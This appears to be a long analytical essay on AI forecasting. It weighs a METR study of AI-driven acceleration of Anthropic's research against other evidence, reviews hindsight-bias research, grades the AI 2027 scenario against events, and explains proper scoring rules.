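METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team didn't try the unreleased models but had benchmark scores for them and knew when most employees had first been able to use each one. Those access dates matter because a model can speed up research long before its launch.

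METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, and METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

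The unreleased models help answer the question that Mythos Preview left open. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the internal scores rule that out.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

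Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The redactions also cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders have to take this finding on trust, although it is one of the most important for takeoff speed.

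### Closer to the feedback loop

To estimate takeoff speed from a benchmark score, a forecaster has to infer a trend from the score, a cause from the trend, and then the cause's future effect. METR looked for the cause directly by examining how much AI is already speeding up AI research. If the speedup is large, the first half of the feedback loop is working, but it remains uncertain whether the effect compounds.

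The method of the worked calculation can show how much this is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large AI-driven acceleration by late 2026 had probability 0.8 if takeoff will be fast and 0.4 if it will be slow. Suppose also that METR was five times as likely to reach its conclusion if the acceleration is really large. The likelihood ratio for fast takeoff is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 5 + 0.2}{0.4 \times 5 + 0.6} \approx 1.6$$

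which raises a 30% belief to 41%. With the weaker link between a benchmark trend and takeoff, no number of releases could have raised it above 39%. Proof that the acceleration was large would raise it to 46%.

Even so, the study covers only the approach to takeoff. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect a slow climb from SAR to superintelligence usually attribute it to something outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's results give them no reason to change their minds about that. This seems right, and it's a reason to revise timelines more than estimates of takeoff speed.

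### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimated that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. She asks readers to imagine each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside.

She estimates that if training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. If labor and experiments matter equally, the labor speed-up has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs a growing speed-up to keep the new pace, which raises her estimate to around 10 times.

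Anthropic's staff reported a similar number, 12, through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

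Tadepalli tested these numbers by asking what a company should be willing to give up for its AI. If researchers were 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its frontier models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question and estimated from their answers that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labor speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

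He also suspects that Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments faster than usual, since more productive researchers can make use of more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a different thing. Greenblatt's model of research, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows why this matters. Let $L$ be the labor speed-up and $C$ the computing power for research as a multiple of its trend. The pace of progress is then roughly

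$$0.35 + 0.65\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

The exponents are Greenblatt's. The other two numbers are the approximate shares of progress due to training compute and to algorithms, chosen to reproduce his and Tadepalli's results. Doubling only the labor speed gives a pace of 1.30, and doubling only the computing power gives 1.24. Doubling both gives 1.65, so a pace well within METR's range requires far less than a tenfold speed-up.

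Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. He infers this from what Anthropic would have wanted to do rather than from data about what it did, and METR saw internal evidence that he didn't, so his argument doesn't refute METR's 80%. But if he is right, the study is weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, which has to continue even when the supply of chips doesn't grow.

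### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times the old pace. (METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7.) This put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in February the group had graded progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

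The group's own model had made this look very unlikely. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4%. That partly reflects his assumptions in August, when Lifland and colleagues reported that his median estimate of AI's speed-up to coding was 2x. Even if AI had sped up all research labor that much, Greenblatt's formula would give an overall pace of only 1.3x.

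The forecasters updated the model by keeping its parameter ranges, discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and looking at when SAR arrived in the rest. They then compared the result with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping futures with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
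| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labor speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May made the median later. Futures that reached 1.7 in November had usually been growing faster than that, so the extra condition selected slower ones.

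All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Two of them rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, so any exaggeration would affect both.

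### New parameters or a new model

When a result happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the forecasters can keep the model and change their beliefs about its parameters, which is what filtering does. Or they can suspect that the model leaves out something important, in which case the futures that remain after filtering may be no more reliable than the ones they discarded.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% doubt that the model is sound. The surprise had a 4% chance if the model is sound and, as a guess, a 30% chance if it isn't. The doubt should then rise to

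$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.04} \approx 45\%$$

So the forecaster should now think the model is almost as likely to be wrong as right. This conclusion depends on the 30% figure, which needs a justification. If the result had only a 10% chance of occurring when the model is wrong, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to just 22%. With the 30% figure, it rises from 10% to 77% for someone whose settings gave the result a 1% chance.

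This can change the forecast a lot. Say the filtered model puts the chance of SAR arriving by the end of 2027 at 85%, and a forecaster who distrusted the model would put it at 25%. With 45% doubt about the model, the combined forecast is 58%, compared with 85% from filtering alone.

Someone who doubts the model could still expect a faster takeoff, because the model may have missed something that makes AI more useful for research than anyone assumed. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's parameters and its structure as explanations for their error, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about which was responsible.

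The futures that survive the filter can be checked on at least one point. In the median one, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about the most important parts of training, or with Astra's poor judgment in Epoch's pilot experiment, although Anthropic's internal models may be better than Astra. If AI was worse than that at choosing experiments, something else caused the acceleration, and the February date is based on the wrong cause.

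A third possibility is that METR's estimate is too high. Filtering on 1.7 assumes it is correct. If a forecaster who fully trusts the model gives a true acceleration of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and thinks METR is five times as likely to report such a figure when it's true as when it's false, they should raise that probability to only 17%. To think METR's estimate is more likely right than wrong, they have to believe that METR's evidence is more than 24 times as likely if the estimate is right as if it's wrong, or that their 4% was a poor forecast.

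### Whether the surprise was justified

Mowshowitz thinks Greenblatt's forecast was poor. By his account, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before the study. Mowshowitz made only minor updates after the study because he had already made major ones, and he wrote that anyone making a major update now had probably made a mistake earlier.

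A large update doesn't prove that a forecaster made a mistake, since results to which a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. But much of the news was already public, and a forecaster who had given Anthropic's statements moderate weight would have updated less in November. Discounting those statements was also reasonable, because the staff surveys were weak. The study was informative because METR is independent and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

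Greenblatt had also said beforehand what would change his mind. In April he wrote *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* for Redwood Research. By his formula, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 requires a labor speed-up of at least 3.8 with computing power on trend, so if he believes METR, his condition is nearly met. His earlier estimate may still have been too low, but a large revision would be consistent with what he wrote then.

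In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't go as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### One company's evidence

Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers. Redacting for that reason doesn't obviously push the estimate up or down. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed how much was missing, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team of experts might therefore have estimated 1.4 from the same data.

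Anthropic's public and private statements differed slightly. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

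Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's newer models have since caught up with its rivals' in public. If AI's help were now the main driver of progress, a lab with less of it shouldn't be catching up.

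But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 29, 2026). Things may have changed since October, or he may have meant faster releases, which don't require faster growth in capability. He gave no figure comparable to METR's, so the October report deserves more weight.

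Data on everyday work also suggest caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. For 80% success, an extrapolation from ECI scores gives nearly 27 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the real-work horizons look too short. And an AI that reliably handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. Naam's comparison therefore counts more against long extrapolations of the time horizon than against METR's estimate for Anthropic.

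Tadepalli complains that people's updates have been "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who raised their probability of fast takeoff after METR's study should have lowered it after DeepMind's October report, though by less, because DeepMind was describing itself while METR was studying another company.

### Pretraining loss and better algorithms

Two companies have since published data on the quality of their algorithms and base models, which are closer to the feedback loop than benchmark scores. On November 22, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reported the company's pretraining loss over time, measured by how well its base models predict OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

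Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. Compute therefore seems unlikely to explain a speedup. If OpenAI's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, then for compute alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, it would have to grow at least $4^7$-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year. Better algorithms or better data must have caused most of the speedup.

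We can't tell from the loss record whether people or AI found those improvements. A single important discovery could also have produced most of the fall, which would make the fall a level shift. And the test covers one kind of text, so it's unclear how much of the gain carries over to research judgment.

On December 4, Kaplan reported in a post for Anthropic that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute. This supports METR's view that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It should also make forecasters a little less confident when they infer a model's size from its price, as Todd did for Mythos Preview.

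Kaplan's account, like OpenAI's data, doesn't show how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so rapid algorithmic progress at a company with a growing supply of chips doesn't show how fast progress would be with a fixed supply.

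## Nixon's journeys of 1972: how people misremember their own forecasts

After METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote that anyone making a major update had probably made a mistake earlier. To check that claim, we need to know what people expected before the study, but their memories are a poor guide. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overrate how predictable it was or how strongly they predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. In one of the earliest experiments on this bias, students tried to recall their own forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union.

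### Recalling a forecast

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. The students didn't know that a memory test would follow. Between two weeks and several months later, they filled in the same questionnaire, trying to repeat their original numbers. If they couldn't remember a number, they gave the one they thought they would have chosen at the time. They then said which outcomes they believed had happened.

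Of the 116 students who completed both parts, about two-thirds erred mostly in the expected direction, recalling probabilities that were too high for outcomes that had happened and too low for those that hadn't. The bias was clearer for outcomes that students thought had happened, affecting 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For outcomes that hadn't happened, it affected 57%, which could easily be chance.

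The 84% is the number people tend to quote, as the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence does in a book chapter for analysts. But it counts the people who leaned the wrong way, not how far they leaned, and pure chance would produce about 50%. To show the size of the error, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median recalled probabilities. If a student had originally given an outcome $x$ percent, the typical recalled figure was

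$$54 + 0.37x \ \text{ if it happened}, \qquad 7 + 0.63x \ \text{ if it didn't}$$

Students who had forecast 50% typically remembered forecasting 72.5% if they thought the event had happened and 38.5% if they thought it hadn't. Those who had forecast 20% remembered about 61% or 20%, respectively. The 61% is shaky because few outcomes with low probabilities happened, and some of the medians come from five or fewer answers. Nearly half of the original students also missed the second session, and the researchers had to reach them by mail.

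The errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. Of the outcomes students had given a 5% chance, 16% had happened, by their own account. But hardly any of the outcomes they *remembered* putting below 30% had happened. Making an explicit forecast didn't seem to reduce the bias, since it was about the same in other students who had made no forecasts and only guessed afterward what they would have said.

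### Judging a known outcome

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group wasn't told the result. Each of four other groups was told a different result, only one of which was true. Everyone then judged how likely each result had been. In one version, people who didn't know the result gave a British victory 34%, and people who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Over 24 such comparisons, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The Olympiad bet's likelihood ratio was also 2, so hearing that something happened can distort a judgment as much as the Olympiad result should have shifted one.

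Some of this rise could be legitimate, since people learn something about such wars from how one turns out. Fischhoff therefore asked other participants to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result. Their answers were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, participants guessed what other students who didn't know the result had answered. Those guesses were 8.7 points too high, so people also overestimate how much others foresaw.

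### Three forms of the bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three errors that people often confuse. The first is misremembering one's own forecast, as when a forecaster who gave Mythos Preview's hacking scores a 20% chance recalls saying 40%. The second is thinking the outcome was inevitable, perhaps because such a large model was bound to be good at hacking. The third is thinking that one could have foreseen it, whether or not one did. A forecaster with a perfect written record can't easily make the first error but can still make the other two.

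Experiments suggest that the three components of hindsight bias have partly different causes, although Roese and Vohs consider the evidence sparse. A good explanation mainly strengthens the sense that the outcome was inevitable. Surprising results can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Commentators offer several such explanations within hours of a model release. People's sense of what they could have foreseen depends more on their motives. Those who feel responsible for a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders, who include most people who comment on AI releases, tend to say that they knew it would happen.

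People can misremember a forecast before anyone knows whether it was right. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people's recalled estimates shifted even when they had learned only the values of other items of the same kind. Their new estimates also improved, so the shift was a side effect of learning. Someone who follows AI news closely may therefore misremember a forecast for a model that hasn't come out yet.

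### How large it is, and what helps

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which it described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which means the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions than for other material, so the bias is probably smaller than average for real events such as model releases.

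Recent replications disagree. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. But Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12, so it would be rash to rely on either figure alone. Neither replication tested how well people recall forecasts they had actually made, which matters most for judging a track record.

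*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Expertise doesn't reliably reduce it either. The 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians who gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to find a tenth may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. They call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to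 reduce the bias didn't find less of it, on average, than other studies. That average covers all kinds of remedies, including useless ones, so this method may well work, but I don't expect it to remove the bias entirely.

People can also undo some of the bias when asked for both a hindsight and a foresight judgment. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first judged its likelihood in hindsight, at 59% on average. When they then judged it as if before the event, the average fell to 49%.

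### What a bad memory does to an update

Suppose a forecaster considers a fast trend and a slow trend equally likely. A strong result has a 30% chance under the fast trend and a 10% chance under the slow one, so the forecaster gives it a 20% chance overall. If the result comes in, the likelihood ratio of 3 should raise belief in the fast trend from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the forecaster remembers saying 40%, because both conditional forecasts have drifted up by 20 points, to 50% and 30%. The ratio falls to 1.67 and the belief rises only to 62.5%, which is half the correct update. For someone with a 30% belief in fast takeoff and the 0.6 / 0.4 link from the worked calculation, the same error moves the belief to 32% instead of 34%.

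The loss depends on how unevenly the two forecasts drift. If hindsight doubles the odds of each, they become 46% and 18%, and the belief still reaches 72%. If both follow the line from the Nixon study, they become 65% and 58%, and the belief reaches only 53%. Fischhoff found that less likely outcomes gained more in hindsight, so some of this convergence is realistic.

The forecaster also learns too little about their own judgment. Suppose they gave each of ten events a 20% chance and five happened. If 20% was right every time and the events were independent, five or more would happen only about 3% of the time, which is a clear warning. But if they misremember giving 40% to the five that happened, that chance rises to 14%, and the result is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

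Misremembering a rival's forecast can be just as harmful. Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their forecasts of 8% and 16% for Olympiad gold. If they hadn't, and people later remembered Christiano's number as 16%, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the medal would have been no evidence about whose view was better.

### What AI 2027's authors had forecast

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the people behind AI 2027 had moved their predictions later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded that the articles had misstated both the old and new forecasts. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident a major milestone would arrive in 2027. Several articles compared the group's old mode, the single most likely year, with a newer prediction based on medians. A median is the date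 by which arrival is as likely as not, and it falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Some articles also took the default result on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, but it used Lifland's assumptions.

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Anyone who took the year in the title as the original forecast would get a delay of about three and a half years. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035, so comparing 2027 with that new date would give a delay of more than seven years. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

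So people can misreport a published forecast within nine months, even though anyone can look it up. But the episode is poor evidence of hindsight bias. Journalists were describing other people's forecasts, and they could have confused a mode with a median on the day of publication. Nobody yet knew when AGI would arrive. The error was also in the wrong direction for hindsight bias. By January, arrival in 2027 looked less likely than before, so the bias should have led people to remember the forecast as giving 2027 a lower probability than it did.

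The coming year may provide a better test of hindsight bias. If AGI arrives in 2027, the bias would lead people to remember AI 2027 as a more confident forecast than it was. Comparing their memories with the dated medians would show the size of the error.

The group's record of its own forecasts also has gaps. Kokotajlo's medians for 2018 and early 2020 are rough inferences from probabilities he gave for 2040. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he writes, "I forget why I updated", so nobody can tell whether the update was a good one.

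### A record to write before a release

Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, recommended writing down one's predictions and the reasons for them. But Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca, in *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?*, cite research suggesting that people become overconfident when they justify a prediction in writing. A forecaster can guard against this by writing the numbers first and then adding two or three reasons why the result might go the other way.

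Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives fast takeoff a 39% probability, and the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The forecaster will then look at the horizon of the best model released 3.6 months after that one. Allowing for an error of one doubling in either direction, that horizon should be about 54 hours (likely range 27 to 108) if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and about 108 hours (likely range 54 to 216) if the pace has doubled. The forecaster also guesses that a doubled pace has probability 0.4 if takeoff will be fast and 0.2 if it will be slow.

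| Measured horizon | Chance at the steady pace | Chance at the doubled pace | Planned belief in fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 54 hours | 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 54 to 108 hours | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Over 108 hours | 16% | 50% | 45% |

The planned beliefs average 39% when weighted by how likely each result is, as they should. The record also needs a date, a rule for what happens if METR can't measure the model, and any rival's forecast in the rival's own words. It should be kept where the forecaster can't quietly edit it, which also lets it be scored later.

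If the horizon turns out to be 120 hours and the forecaster wants to go to 60% instead of 45%, they should write down what else they learned from the release. If they learned nothing else, they should stay at 45%.

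## AI 2027 graded against events: telling skill from luck

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that begins in the spring of 2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. It gives figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way, so anyone can grade it against events. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded it in February and August 2026, and the grade depended a lot on which predictions the group counted and how it averaged them.

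### What a pace of 65% means

The February review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario was published. The scenario had predicted that valuation for June, two or three months after publication, so the pace was somewhat under 0.5. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

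The group sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged the categories in several ways, getting results between 58% and 66%, which it summarized as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. If those seven had an average pace of exactly 100%, the other eight averaged 53%.

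The group prefers to average categories because it is less sure what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce than how much computing power there will be. That's a good reason, but a grader should choose the weights before seeing the results. The table shows the scenario's takeoff, which fills 2027, stretched by each of the three figures.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length |
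|---|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 months |

Takeoff is longer in this table only because the calculation stretches everything by the same factor. Slow progress in 2025, before AI did much research, is compatible with a quick takeoff later. When the group published the grades, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

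The same measurement can also give different paces depending on which forecast it is compared with. At 80% success, METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, which contained an error.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, sounds much more favorable because it put progress only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September. But only six months had passed since the scenario was published, so a one-month lag means progress ran at about 83% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the lag would have been about two months.

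### Behind in February, ahead in November

The prediction most relevant to takeoff was how much AI would speed up AI research, and in February actual progress was far behind it. The group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, partly because a METR experiment found that programmers took longer when they could use AI. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, almost nine months earlier. A member of AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since the speed-up had grown a lot during the year.

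In August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This removed one of the worst misses, the forecast of 85% on a coding benchmark, although it makes sense to replace old checkpoints with newer ones. Their largest remaining error was the forecast of how prominent AI would be in a public survey. They also noted that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

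Then METR published its study of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. (The scenario's figure for the end of 2026, 1.9, is slightly higher than the 1.7 they derived from METR, but it covers only software research. Their 1.7 is for overall progress, part of which comes from growth in computing power.) So in nine months their assessment of this part of the scenario went from much too fast to too slow. Some of that change was real, and some came from replacing the group's own guess with better evidence.

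Other measures fit neither verdict. No single pace describes the scenario, because it was too slow about money and too fast about time horizons. AI 2027 has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A central run of the 2025 model has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success by the end of 2026. In November, the longest horizon METR had measured was 27 hours at the lower bar of 50% success, although on harder tasks than before.

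### Scoring probabilities

A scenario gives one value for each date. Missing by a third is a worse error for a forecaster who was sure of the number than for one who gave a wide range. To judge skill, a grader therefore needs the forecaster's probabilities and a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe.

For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the stated probability of yes, and let $o$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is

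$$(p - o)^2$$

If a forecaster believes the probability is $b$ but states $p$, the expected Brier score is $b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$. This is lowest, and therefore best, when $p$ equals $b$, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Both scores for the Olympiad bet are below, treating the two men's limits of 8% and 16% as their exact forecasts.

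| | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | −2.53 | 0.006 | −0.08 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | −1.83 | 0.026 | −0.17 |

After the gold medals, Yudkowsky's logarithmic score is better by 0.69, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 2 in his favor. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores always equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so adding up these differences is the same as updating on who has the better view.

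Many AI forecasts are about a quantity, such as a time horizon. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the result $y$. If $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the result will be at most $x$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("will it be at most 10 hours?", "at most 11?"), and lower is better. Suppose three forecasters all expect the next model's horizon to be one doubling longer, but with different amounts of confidence.

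| Forecast | CRPS if the gain is 1 doubling | CRPS if the gain is 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Exactly 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the size of the error. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than the CRPS does. If the gain is 2 doublings, the narrow-range forecaster gave that result a probability density about 450 times lower than the wide-range forecaster did.

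### Twelve points that count as one

If a forecaster predicts the longest time horizon for each of the next 12 months and comes close every time, that is weaker evidence of skill than 12 independent successes would be. The record can't fall and rarely leaps, so someone who is right about June will probably be right about July too. Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, each continuing from the one before, so a mistake about 2025 would carry over into every later period.

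If $n$ errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. For 12 points with a correlation of 0.8, this is 12/9.8, or about 1.2. A correlation of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance comes from something all the points share, such as a wrong guess about the general speed of progress. Adding more points hardly helps, since even an infinite number would be worth only 1.25.

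Errors in different measures of AI progress are also correlated, because the same few models produce most of the results. If the 15 graded predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, they would provide about as much information as 2.3 independent predictions, which is very little evidence about anyone's skill, whichever average is used.

A grader can avoid some of this by scoring each step from the last observed value. Say a surprising model in the first month puts the horizon one doubling above the forecast, and growth then follows the forecast for 11 months. Scored on levels, the forecaster was wrong 12 times. Scored on steps, they were wrong once. With the logarithmic score nothing gets lost, because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the earlier ones:

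$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

However, the forecaster must have given probabilities for what would follow each possible result. AI 2027 describes a single path, so it can't supply them, but the group's later simulation model can. Measurement noise still makes neighboring steps correlated, as in the worked calculation.

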